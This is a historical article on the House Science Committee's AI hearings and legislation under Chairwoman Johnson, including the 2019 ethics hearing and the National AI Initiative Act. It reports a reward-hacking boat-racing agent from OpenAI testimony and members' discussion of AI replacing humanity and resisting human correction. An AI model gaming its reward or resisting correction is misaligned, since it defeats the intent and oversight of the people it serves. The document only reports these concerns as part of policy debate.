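# Eddie Bernice Johnson and the House Science Committee's AI Agenda, 2019–2022

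## Johnson's chairmanship and the committee's powers over AI policy

Eddie Bernice Johnson (1934–2023) was a Texas Democrat who served in the US House of Representatives from 1993 to 2023. From January 3, 2019 to January 3, 2023, she chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), which oversees civilian federal research and the agencies that fund or conduct it. While she was chair, the committee held hearings on the ethics, workforce effects and risks of artificial intelligence and wrote H.R. 6216, which became the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

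Johnson was a nurse by training and worked at the Dallas Veterans Administration Hospital before she won a seat in the Texas legislature in 1972. Twenty years later, she became the first registered nurse elected to Congress. In December 2010 she became the Science Committee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, and held that position for the eight years that Republicans ran the House. After Democrats won the House in November 2018, they chose her as chair. She was the first African American and the first woman in the post, as House Science Committee Democrats noted in *Congresswoman Eddie Bernice Johnson Elected Science, Space, and Technology Committee Chairwoman* (2019).

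Chairing the House Science Committee gave Johnson considerable influence over what federal science agencies did about AI but almost none over what companies did with it, because of how the House divides work among its committees.

### What the committee oversees

House Rule X assigns subjects to each standing committee, and the House refers each bill to the committee or committees whose subjects it touches. *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2019) reprints the Science Committee's list of fourteen subjects. AI is not on the list, so the committee addressed it under a general item, "scientific research, development, and demonstration", and through the agencies it oversees.

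Three of those agencies matter most for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and education, mostly at universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and voluntary standards but is not a regulator. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates research policy across agencies. Rule X does not mention OSTP, but the committee's rules put it under the Subcommittee on Research and Technology with NSF and NIST, so one subcommittee covered most of the government's work on civilian AI research.

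The committee also oversees NASA and the Energy Department's civilian research. The department is less obviously an AI agency than NSF, but its laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers.

Other committees hold the powers people usually associate with regulating AI. Consumer protection belongs to Energy and Commerce, civil rights to Judiciary, defense to Armed Services and taxation to Ways and Means. A bill to punish a lender for using a discriminatory algorithm would therefore have gone to a committee Johnson did not chair.

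Facial recognition shows the limits of the committee's powers. In its *117th Congress Oversight Plan* (2021), the House Science Committee raised the misidentification of people by law enforcement, particularly people of color, and undertook to explore how NIST and other science agencies could evaluate the technology's performance. It listed facial recognition as a topic to coordinate with the Homeland Security Committee, and technology trends affecting consumers as one to coordinate with Energy and Commerce. Johnson's committee could ask how often the software was wrong and pay for better tests, but it could not by itself move a bill to stop a police department from using it.

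The committee's oversight power was broader than its power to legislate. Rule X also gives the committee a "special oversight function", a standing duty to review laws and government activities relating to nonmilitary research and development. The committee's *116th Congress Oversight Plan* (2019) treats this as authority over science and technology issues throughout the government. For example, members could hold a hearing on AI research at the National Institutes of Health, although bills about that agency go to Energy and Commerce.

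### From a hearing to a funded program

Under the House Science Committee's 2019 rules, Johnson called the meetings, announced the date and subject of each hearing, and decided whether a bill went to a subcommittee or stayed with the full committee. She also had to approve any investigation opened in the committee's name. She could issue subpoenas on her own authority after notifying the ranking member, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma. Republicans controlled a third of the committee's budget left after some shared salaries, and used it to pay their own staff.

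The majority also picks most of the witnesses. The rules set no ratio, but if more than half of the minority's members ask, the minority can call its own witnesses for at least one day of hearings on the subject. It usually gets less than that. Hill Heat's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* (2019), for example, lists four witnesses for a joint subcommittee hearing in July 2019 and marks one as the minority's.

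Witnesses at a hearing file written testimony, 48 hours ahead where practicable, and summarize it in five minutes. Members then question them for five minutes each, alternating between the parties, and have two weeks afterwards to send written questions, whose answers go into the record. Hearings do not change the law, but staff can draft from the record, members can cite it when they defend a bill, and agency officials learn what the people who write their statutes care about.

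If the chair wants a law, the next step is a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. At the end of Johnson's first term as chair, Democrats held 22 seats to the Republicans' 17, so they could approve a bill in markup without Republican votes. The bill then needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president.

The Science Committee writes *authorizations*, which are laws that create a program and may set a ceiling on its funding. The money itself comes from an *appropriation*, a separate law that the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write, normally every year, so a program may be signed into law without receiving any money.

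Suppose Congress passes a law requiring NSF to run a grant program on detecting bias in AI systems, and authorizes $40 million a year for five years. The Science Committee has done its part by settling who may apply, what a proposal must contain and what NSF must report back. The members who wrote the bill can truthfully announce a $200 million program, but NSF has not yet received any money.

In the annual spending bill, appropriators may then provide the full $40 million, $10 million, or nothing. If they hold NSF's research budget at last year's level and leave the new program out, NSF can still start it, but only with money it would otherwise have spent on other grants. Its director might set aside $5 million. At that rate, the program would spend $25 million of its authorized $200 million over five years. Laws of this kind often make a program subject to available funds, in which case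 the shortfall doesn't violate the law.

The dollar figures in a Science Committee bill are best read as authorizing funding rather than providing it. The bill's instructions to agencies were a more dependable tool for Johnson, because writing guidance, convening a panel or adding a requirement to grant applications costs comparatively little, and an agency can often begin with the staff it already has.

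### AI policy before the Democratic majority

The committee had already taken up AI while Republicans held the majority. On June 26, 2018, two of its subcommittees held a joint hearing, and the committee published the transcript as *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who presided, opened by distinguishing narrow AI, built for one task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities across many tasks. She thought AGI was decades away and said her constituents worried more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

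Two of the witnesses disagreed about AGI. Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, told members that the computation behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. That was a roughly 300,000-fold increase, compared with the twelvefold increase expected from the usual pace of improvement in computer chips. OpenAI expected the growth to continue for another five years, and Brockman argued that nobody could confidently rule out AGI in the near term. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, thought general AI unlikely to arrive for decades, if at all. When Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked about the disagreement, Persons answered that many in the field were "mildly skeptical" of the faster timetable because no one had settled what intelligence is.

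Their advice to Congress differed less than their forecasts. Brockman mainly recommended that the government start measuring progress in AI. Persons wanted standards for data labeling and safety, and research on explainability, meaning ways to show why a system reached its result. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the education nonprofit AI4ALL, called for publicly funded research and warned that a lack of diversity among AI developers would be a main cause of biased algorithms. Nearly all of this was work for NSF or NIST, so the committee could act on it without another committee's approval. But Persons also favored "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and most of the regulators who would run them answer to other committees.

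Members of both parties also talked about China. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who then chaired the full committee, cited estimates that China would invest $7 billion in AI through 2030. Randy Weber, another Texas Republican, asked the three witnesses for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot, and all three said yes.

As ranking member, Johnson submitted a written statement, which House Science Committee Democrats published as *Ranking Member Johnson's Opening Statement for Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2018). She asked the committee to support "safe, responsible development of AI" and to help prevent algorithmic bias. She devoted most of the statement, though, to calling for federal investment in basic research, including the social and behavioral sciences, and in training for students and experienced workers. She warned that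 other countries were already spending heavily and that world leadership was "open for the taking". She proposed no regulation but asked for sustained funding of "research, education, and coordination activities", all of which her committee could authorize.

The committee advanced two relevant bills the next day. Smith and Johnson sponsored the National Quantum Initiative Act together, which set up a coordinated federal program for quantum research and became law that December. The other bill reauthorized NIST and directed it to keep supporting the development of AI. The House passed the NIST bill by voice vote in September, according to the House Science Committee's *Report on Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2018), but the bill went no further.

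Experts cited in Axios's *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018) thought the White House had done little on AI. In September 2018, the Republican and the Democrat who led a different House panel, on information technology, publicly called for a plan to keep the American lead in AI.

On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and give researchers better access to federal data and computing power. It also gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal involvement in AI technical standards and told the Office of Management and Budget to prepare guidance for agencies on regulating AI applications. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so agencies had to pay for the work from the funds Congress gave them. Johnson criticized the order.

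In June 2019 the Trump administration updated the national AI research plan, which the Obama White House had issued in 2016. The original plan had seven priorities, including long-term research, safety and security, workforce needs, and the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. The update kept all seven and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and the private sector. Ethics had therefore been a research priority under presidents of both parties. How much weight and money it would get was still undecided, as was whether Congress would write any of it into law so that a later president could not simply withdraw it.

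### What changed in 2019

AI was not one of Johnson's main priorities when she became chair. *Ranking Member Johnson Statement on Election Results and Seeking Chairmanship* (2018), released by House Science Committee Democrats, lists three priorities: American leadership in innovation, climate change, and restoring the committee's credibility as a place that respects science. AI could only fit under the first, as one of several unnamed "emerging areas". The House Science Committee's *Report of Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2021) records that the first full-committee hearing of her chairmanship, on February 13, 2019, was about climate science.

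Johnson's third priority, defending scientists from "political and ideological attacks", was a rebuke to her predecessor, Smith. He had clashed repeatedly with climate scientists, and The Lugar Center's *House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* describes his three terms as a partisan turn for a committee whose members had traditionally backed research funding together. Under Smith, the committee had also gone through the abstracts of thousands of NSF grants and listed several thousand awards as questionable. Johnson's promise mattered for AI too, because the committee had to work through NSF and the other science agencies for nearly everything it could do about AI, and a majority in conflict with those agencies would have had trouble doing so.

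The clearest change for AI was in oversight. The committee's summary of its 2017 plan under Smith mentions autonomous vehicles but not AI itself. Johnson's February 2019 plan made emerging technology one of four general themes and named AI, commercial facial recognition and deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings. The committee said these technologies had a public record of failures and misapplications "that should be investigated". The plan still gave them only a single paragraph, shared with gene editing and medical devices. AI also moved up to the full committee, which took up its social and ethical implications in June 2019, exactly a year after the subcommittees' hearing.

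Taking the majority let Democrats choose different subjects and witnesses, but the committee held about as many hearings under Johnson as under Smith. The Lugar Center counts 80 hearings on all subjects in Smith's last two years, 81 in Johnson's first two, which the pandemic cut short, and 72 in her next two. Hearings on policy and legislation rose from 25 to 32 and then fell to 13.

The election did not change the committee's jurisdiction or its dependence on appropriators. Republicans controlled the Senate and Trump was president until January 2021, so an AI bill that only Democrats liked had no realistic path into law during Johnson's first term as chair. She needed the support of Lucas, who had been the committee's vice chair under Smith and shared her interest in federal research and in keeping ahead of China. They introduced H.R. 6216 together in March 2020.

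## What the committee's AI hearings examined, 2019 to 2022

The House Science Committee held its broadest AI hearing of the period, on the technology's societal and ethical implications, on June 26, 2019. It already had an AI bill before it. At the May *Members' Day Hearing*, Johnson (2019) told colleagues that Daniel Lipinski had submitted testimony on his Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act. Jim Baird, the Indiana Republican who led for the minority at the June hearing, said the committee would spend the next few months on a bipartisan bill for a national AI strategy, and Lucas wrote much the same in his statement.

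### The witnesses of June 2019

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted Congress to regulate the technology. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) describes harm that government agencies had already done with automated systems. Arkansas used one to calculate how much home care chronically ill Medicaid patients would receive. Because of an error, many received far too little, and some could not eat when they were hungry or turn over to prevent bedsores. Whittaker thought this might have continued if Legal Aid of Arkansas had not sued and eventually audited the system.

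Whittaker's immigration example involved a deliberate change to an algorithm rather than an error. Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used a risk algorithm to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. In 2017 the agency changed the algorithm so that it could only recommend detention. That year it detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The numbers don't show how much of the increase came from the software and how much from the agency's tougher policy. But they support her broader argument that making a system more accurate doesn't protect people if those running it have already chosen the result.

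Whittaker made four requests:

- Government agencies and companies should assess an algorithm's likely effects before they buy or use it, with input from the people it would affect. AI Now had published a framework for agencies in 2018, modeled partly on environmental reviews, and Canada had adopted it.
- Technology companies should waive trade secrecy where it prevents oversight.
- Companies should disclose, by name and vendor, any AI involved in decisions about consumers.
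- Congress should strengthen protections for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors at technology companies.

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, doubted the request on trade secrets and asked how companies could give them up without losing ground to China and other competitors, according to the House Science Committee's transcript. Whittaker replied that she wanted independent auditors and researchers studying bias and accuracy to have access, and the public to know which companies were licensing AI to whom. She did not want companies to open everything to everyone. This was much narrower than the demand McNerney had objected to, but it would still need a law.

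She had little faith in the ethics principles companies were adopting, because no public body enforced them. Google had promised not to build technology that violated human rights principles, but whistleblowers then revealed that it was developing a censored search engine for China.

Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, was mostly interested in measurement. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he argued that AI had recently become "good enough" to deploy, and that people should ask whom it was good enough for, and at what tasks. On a well-known image recognition test, a computer's five best guesses included a correct label for about 72% of pictures in 2010 and over 97% in 2017. But such systems could still fail badly on people or products missing from their training data.

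Clark divided AI failures into two kinds. Some came from how people built a system, as when Google Photos labeled a Black man a gorilla, probably because Google had gathered too little data and done too little testing. Others came from the learning algorithm or the goal its designers set. He thought the first kind was more common and more damaging in 2019, but the second might matter more in the long run.

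Clark wanted government to test AI products continually for harmful failures such as bias, perhaps with a "bias test suite" built by NIST. He also asked federal agencies to be more open about the AI they bought, and asked Congress to fund research that combined computer science with law, philosophy and the social sciences. In a footnote, he explained that he could be so blunt because OpenAI did not yet sell commercial products, so it had no business that regulation could hurt.

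Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told members that an Amazon product had made no errors on white men but had been wrong for 31% of women of color. She had started studying bias after face-tracking software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) explains that the 31% figure comes from an audit that asked the software to classify faces as male or female. The audit did not measure how often the software would mistake one person for another, which matters more when police search for a suspect. The result is still very poor for a task that a coin toss gets right half the time. In an earlier audit of other companies' products, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates as high as 47% for women with the skin types most associated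 with Blackness.

Buolamwini also explained how the industry could have overlooked such large gaps. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported 97.35% accuracy on a leading test set of faces, but a separate analysis found that the set was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. If dark-skinned women make up 2% of a test, a program can fail on all of them and still score 98%. She proposed reporting results separately for combinations of traits, such as skin type and gender. She took the idea from Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar who had shown that courts missed discrimination against Black women when they considered race and sex one at a time.

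NIST, the agency Clark wanted to do the testing, had the same problem. Buolamwini compared seven face datasets, including one from NIST in which 82% of the faces were lighter-skinned. A government test suite would therefore have needed better data for its results to be reassuring.

She recommended requiring government-funded researchers to document which demographic groups their studies of people included and left out. She also proposed a 0.5% tax on the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple to pay for public-interest research and support people harmed by AI. She estimated that the tax would raise more than $4 billion.

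Buolamwini wanted independent funding because Amazon executives had publicly attacked the Amazon audit with claims she called verifiably false. More than 70 researchers signed a letter defending the study. Amazon was meanwhile co-sponsoring NSF grants for research on fairness in AI. NSF chose the winners without Amazon's input, but Buolamwini said the arrangement made her less inclined to apply. The committee oversaw NSF, so members could have taken up this complaint directly.

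Georgia Tourassi directed the Health Data Sciences Institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in Tennessee. Her team had built AI tools that extract information from pathology reports for cancer registries. She was optimistic about AI in medicine but warned that many studies promised universal benefits based on one medical center or a small population.

In *Statement of Georgia Tourassi* (2019), Tourassi offered the Human Genome Project as a model. From its earliest stages, the project set aside 3 to 5% of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. She put the project's total cost at $3.6 billion, which would make that share $108 million to $180 million. She said the program had a lasting effect on how researchers, drug companies and medical workers handled genetic data.

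Tourassi also wanted the national laboratories to act as neutral judges, holding sensitive data securely and testing algorithms against standards that researchers had agreed on. The laboratories had the necessary computers and security, but she was recommending a role for her own employer. She left open whether the patient, the hospital that collected the data or the developer should own an algorithm trained on medical records.

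### Which recommendations the committee could act on

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, counted 24 recommendations from the panel. He said the committee did not often get concrete recommendations and hoped it would follow up on many of these. The table groups twelve of the 24 by the House committee mainly responsible for the subject.

| Recommendation | Witness | Main House committee |
|---|---|---|
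| Build tests for bias, possibly at NIST | Clark | Science |
| Fund research across disciplines | Clark | Science |
| Document the groups included in and excluded from federally funded research | Buolamwini | Science, for the agencies it oversees |
| Test sensitive data and algorithms at national laboratories | Tourassi | Science |
| Fund research on ethical, legal and social implications | Tourassi | Science |
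| Disclose the AI that federal agencies buy | Clark | Oversight and Reform |
| Require companies to assess an algorithm's effects | Whittaker | Energy and Commerce |
| Disclose AI used in decisions about consumers | Whittaker | Energy and Commerce |
| Waive trade secrecy that blocks oversight | Whittaker | Judiciary |
| Protect whistleblowers at technology companies | Whittaker | Education and Labor |
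| Change the computer crime law that deters some audits | Buolamwini | Judiciary |
| Tax the revenue of six technology companies | Buolamwini | Ways and Means |

In the table, all of Whittaker's requests fell mainly under the jurisdiction of other committees, while most of Clark's and all of Tourassi's fell under this one's. Members could therefore end up with a research bill without rejecting regulation, just by taking the advice they had the power to follow.

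Interest groups described the hearing in much the same way. Jesse Anderson was a policy fellow at the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers. His account, *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* (Anderson, 2019), reported wide agreement on interdisciplinary research, more resources for researchers and American leadership, but mentioned none of Whittaker's four requests. *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), emphasized that speakers had repeatedly named social science as an area that needed more research. Both accounts were accurate, but neither mentioned that a witness had asked Congress to make companies open their systems to auditors.

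In the last minutes of the hearing, Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee, entered H. Res. 153 into the record. She had joined Brenda Lawrence of Michigan and Ro Khanna of California in introducing the resolution earlier that year. It supported developing guidelines for ethical AI. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and has no legal force, even if the House adopts it. Stevens acknowledged this but called it "a step in that direction".

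### Machine consciousness or "dumb AI"

Beyer thought the 24 recommendations had left out what he called "the Skynet question", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He asked what would happen to society once AI was running the rest of people's lives.

Clark expected AI to become more capable and people to give it more autonomy. He said the responsible course was to build institutions now that would hold up against very powerful systems. If agencies learned to test and measure the systems of 2019, he argued, they would have the staff and methods to assess later ones. He compared this to weather forecasting and said the government lacked the equivalent for AI.

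Beyer then asked Buolamwini whether people should worry about AI becoming conscious without anyone intending it. She answered that this worry "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI". Her example was a recent study in which pedestrian-tracking software missed children more often than adults, a flaw that could cause a self-driving car to hit a child even if the car wasn't sentient. Beyer agreed that such harms mattered, but asked her to also recommend how to protect people if machines did become sentient.

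Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was much more alarmed. He said the Neanderthals had fared badly after meeting humanity's ancestors 200,000 years ago. Now "we are the Neanderthal", he said, and the only question was whether computer engineers or genetic engineers would create humanity's successor. A computer's lack of hands did not reassure him, because plenty of people would act for it in exchange for a good stock tip.

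Sherman thought the two routes differed in one important way, because living things have a survival instinct while a washing machine doesn't care if someone unplugs it. He wanted computers to stay like the washing machine, and asked what share of AI research went into detecting and preventing self-awareness and ambition. None of the witnesses gave a figure.

Clark said OpenAI had a safety team and that much of its work dealt with computers that achieve their assigned goals in ways that harm people. One approach was to have systems learn human values. This did not satisfy Sherman, who said, "I don't want to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence." He wanted a tool that did not seek to affect the world.

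Sherman's danger depended on a machine wanting something for itself, while Clark's required only a badly chosen goal and a system good at pursuing it. In his written testimony, Clark described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of racing, it found a lagoon where it could spin in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, while setting itself on fire. Clark warned that flaws like this could do more harm as developers put more computing power into their systems, unless algorithms and governance improved.

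This also brings Buolamwini's position closer to those of the two congressmen. The boat and the pedestrian tracker both failed because of choices their developers had made, about the goal for the boat and very likely about the data for the tracker. Better testing would help with both problems, but it would do less to address Sherman's worry, since he was asking for a limit on what anyone builds.

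Sherman returned to Buolamwini's answer, saying it was important that computer-driven cars not hit children, but that this was no reason to dismiss the possibility that people were creating their own replacement. His logic was right, because a present harm is not evidence against a later one. But Buolamwini was arguing about priorities, and she had documented cases to support her argument, whereas Sherman relied on an analogy. The institutions Clark proposed were the only proposal in the exchange that addressed both concerns, and the committee had the power to start building them. Clark also asked for continued funding of AI safety research, including tools to check systems for "incorrigible behaviors", meaning resistance to human correction.

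### AI at work

Several members had asked about jobs in June. Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, wanted to know which regions, sectors and groups AI would affect most. Clark told her that nobody on the panel could give a number on employment. He suggested studying the economic effects of existing automation, such as image-analysis software.

Whittaker described how employers used AI on the workers they kept. She said Amazon had warehouse workers wear wrist sensors and used an algorithm to set their work rate, and that the software could automatically dismiss someone who missed the rate too often. Conor Lamb, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked how a union could bargain over such a system when it couldn't get the data needed to understand the system. Whittaker answered that workers had basically no privacy protections and needed a right to contest the software's conclusions about them.

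The Research and Technology Subcommittee held an AI hearing on September 24, 2019. The witnesses were Arthur Lupia, who led NSF's social science directorate; Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist; Rebekah Kowalski of the staffing company ManpowerGroup; and Sue Ellspermann, president of Ivy Tech, Indiana's community college system. Vincent (2019) reported in *Experts Urge Congress to Consider Implications of AI Bias and Human-Robot Interactions* that witnesses urged Congress to confront ethics, bias and the growing interaction between people and robots.

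In a submitted statement, *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for Hearing on AI and the Workforce*, Johnson (2019) warned against rushing to adopt AI in a race with China, Germany and the United Kingdom, writing, "I want to urge caution." She argued that an AI system that seems able to do a task should not necessarily do it, at least without a person involved. She wanted research to show employers the benefits and risks, find ways for AI to complement workers, improve retraining, and tell students which occupations were growing. She did not mention the surveillance and automated dismissals that Whittaker had described in June, practices that research could inform employers about but only labor law could stop.

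### Deepfakes and the later hearings

Of the committee's questions about AI, those on deepfakes led most clearly to a statute. In June 2019 Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, asked how NSF and other agencies could ensure people had tools to detect them. Whittaker supported more research but said Congress should also look at how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube promote sensational content. Clark said anyone reading the research literature could have seen deepfakes coming two years earlier, and suggested that government start reading it to spot the next such problem. Buolamwini wanted more public education. Tourassi cautioned that no detection tool would solve the problem permanently.

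Gonzalez introduced the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act that September. A generative adversarial network, then a leading method for making deepfakes, is a pair of AI models trained against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. The bill directed NSF to support research on manipulated media and NIST to support work on measurements and standards. The Senate's version, which does not outlaw any deepfakes, became law on December 23, 2020.

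The Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee held a hearing on online imposters and disinformation on September 26, 2019, after Gonzalez introduced the bill. It heard from Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, and Camille François of Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns. Lyu had worked on detecting fake videos by measuring how often the people in them blinked.

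On January 29, 2020, the full committee held a hearing on American competitiveness in critical technologies, including AI. The witnesses were Diane Souvaine, who chaired NSF's governing board; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Chaouki Abdallah, who led research at Georgia Tech. Johnson and Lucas introduced H.R. 6216 six weeks later.

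In 2022 the committee returned to the risks of AI. On June 29, the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee held a hearing on privacy and biometric technology, which identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. The witnesses were Candice Wright of the GAO, Charles Romine of NIST and Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University.

The Research and Technology Subcommittee held its hearing on managing AI risks on September 29, while NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework. Elham Tabassi, who was leading that work, appeared with Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech; Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce; and Navrina Singh, founder of Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems.

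## How the National AI Initiative Act was written, passed and carried out

Most of the ideas in H.R. 6216 came from two earlier bills and a research plan by computer scientists. Lipinski had introduced his Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research (GrAITR) Act on April 10, 2019, with Tom Reed, a New York Republican. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Policy Update National AI RD Strategic Plan* traces the GrAITR Act's design to the National Quantum Initiative Act, which Johnson and Smith had sponsored in 2018. The text in Bill Sponsor's *GrAITR Act* (2019) already provided for a White House coordination office, an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee and up to five research centers funded by NSF.

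Lipinski's announcement, published in Suburban Chicagoland as *Lipinski Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster U.S. Leadership in AI Research* (2019), put the bill's cost at $1.6 billion over ten years. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a similar Senate bill, S. 1558, that May. It would have authorized $2.2 billion over five years. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, the Senate bill would have given more money to the Energy Department and the NSF centers, while Lipinski's would have given NIST $90 million a year, compared with $40 million in the Senate bill.

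The researchers published their plan, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), in August 2019. The roadmap argued that universities could no longer do the experiments that mattered, because companies had the data, the computers and, increasingly, the professors. It proposed national research centers, each with about 100 faculty members, 200 AI engineers, 500 students and funding for a decade. It also called for shared datasets, places to test AI systems, and laboratories inside working hospitals, homes and schools.

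The Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* described H.R. 6216 as "heavily influenced and informed" by the plan, which the association's Computing Community Consortium had co-sponsored. The bill supports this account, though the association had an interest in giving it. The bill provided for shared datasets and test facilities, and it required NSF to let grant applicants budget for software engineers. But it was much more cautious than the plan about the centers, limiting their awards to five years and requiring them to compete for renewal.

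### What H.R. 6216 proposed

Democrats Johnson, Lipinski and McNerney and Republicans Lucas, Weber and Pete Olson of Texas introduced the bill on March 12, 2020. In the joint announcement from House Science Committee Republicans, Johnson spoke of trustworthy AI and "principles of ethics, safety, security, fairness, and transparency". Lucas warned that without a national strategy the United States would lose its "narrow global advantage".

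The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), created three bodies to coordinate federal work on AI:

- A National AI Initiative Office within OSTP would be the government's point of contact on AI and support the other two bodies, partly with staff on loan from agencies.
- An interagency committee would write a strategic plan within two years, update it at least every three years, and propose a coordinated AI budget each year.
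- An advisory committee of outside experts, appointed by the Energy Secretary, would tell the president whether the plan was working.

The bill also ordered two studies. NSF would hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, to examine AI's effects on the workforce. The GAO would estimate how much computing power AI research would need over the next five years.

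NSF would set up a program of AI research institutes, which other civilian agencies could also fund. Each institute would work on one sector, such as health or agriculture, or on a problem common to many sectors, such as trustworthiness. An institute focused on one sector would also have to work on the ethical and safety questions AI raised there.

NIST, NSF and the Energy Department each got its own program. NIST would develop voluntary standards, datasets and a risk management framework. Its data-sharing guidance had to cover how to record which populations a dataset included and excluded, much as Buolamwini had recommended in 2019. NSF would pay for research, teaching, graduate traineeships and fellowships. The Energy Department would fund AI research useful to its mission and open its supercomputers to AI researchers.

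### The money

H.R. 6216 authorized about $6.34 billion over five years, in millions of dollars as follows:

| Fiscal year | NSF | Energy | NIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.00 | 200.00 | 64.00 | 1,132.00 |
| 2022 | 911.40 | 214.00 | 70.40 | 1,195.80 |
| 2023 | 956.97 | 228.98 | 77.44 | 1,263.39 |
| 2024 | 1,004.82 | 245.00 | 85.18 | 1,335.00 |
| 2025 | 1,055.06 | 262.16 | 93.70 | 1,410.92 |
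| Five years | 4,796.25 | 1,150.14 | 390.72 | 6,337.11 |

About three-quarters of the total authorization was for NSF. NIST had the most specific duties on trustworthy AI but 6% of the total. Its authorization grew fastest, by 10% a year, compared with 7% for the Department of Energy and 5% for NSF.

The total was nearly three times that of S. 1558, mainly because H.R. 6216 covered NSF's AI research and education in general, not just a few centers. Much of it was probably not new money. McLaughlin reported in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* that the government already planned to spend about $1 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020. The bill's first-year figure for three agencies was only slightly higher.

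The enacted law kept all fifteen annual figures and added $10 million, for 2021 only, for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), bringing the total to about $6.35 billion. The law authorized this money but did not appropriate it, a difference that even specialists could miss. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reported that Congress had "appropriated $400 million to NIST". The statute, in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, only authorizes appropriations, which total slightly less than $400 million.

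It is hard to compare these figures with what Congress then provided. Appropriators fund NSF mainly through broad accounts for research and education, so no line in a spending bill corresponds to the $868 million for 2021. The Act addressed this by requiring a yearly report to Congress on what each main agency was spending on AI.

### Into the defense bill

H.R. 6216 never left the House Science Committee. LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists only one action, the bill's referral to the committee on the day it was introduced. The bill eventually had 17 sponsors, 11 of them Democrats.

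The bill's contents became law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who sat on both the Science and the Armed Services Committees, offered a version as an amendment when Armed Services marked up the NDAA in summer 2020. The House passed the defense bill on July 21. During the floor debate, members also adopted the amendment for a NOAA center offered by Conor Lamb and Mike Garcia, a California Republican, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020).

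The NDAA was attractive because Congress passes one every year. A separate AI bill would have needed floor time in both chambers during an election year and a pandemic, and most bills never get it. AI also had obvious military uses, so it did not look out of place in a defense bill. Senator Martin Heinrich had tried the same approach a year earlier. In his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*, he argued that AI would have national security implications and pointed to China's use of it for surveillance of the Uighurs.

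The Senate's NDAA had no matching text, so negotiators could have dropped the AI provisions when they combined the two chambers' bills. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a separate AI bill, S. 3891, which authorized six NSF institutes at $50 million a year. The negotiators kept the House provisions, and the House approved the combined bill in December. In a joint statement reported by House Science Committee Republicans, Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate Commerce Committee and both Armed Services Committees and called the Act one of their committee's "signature achievements".

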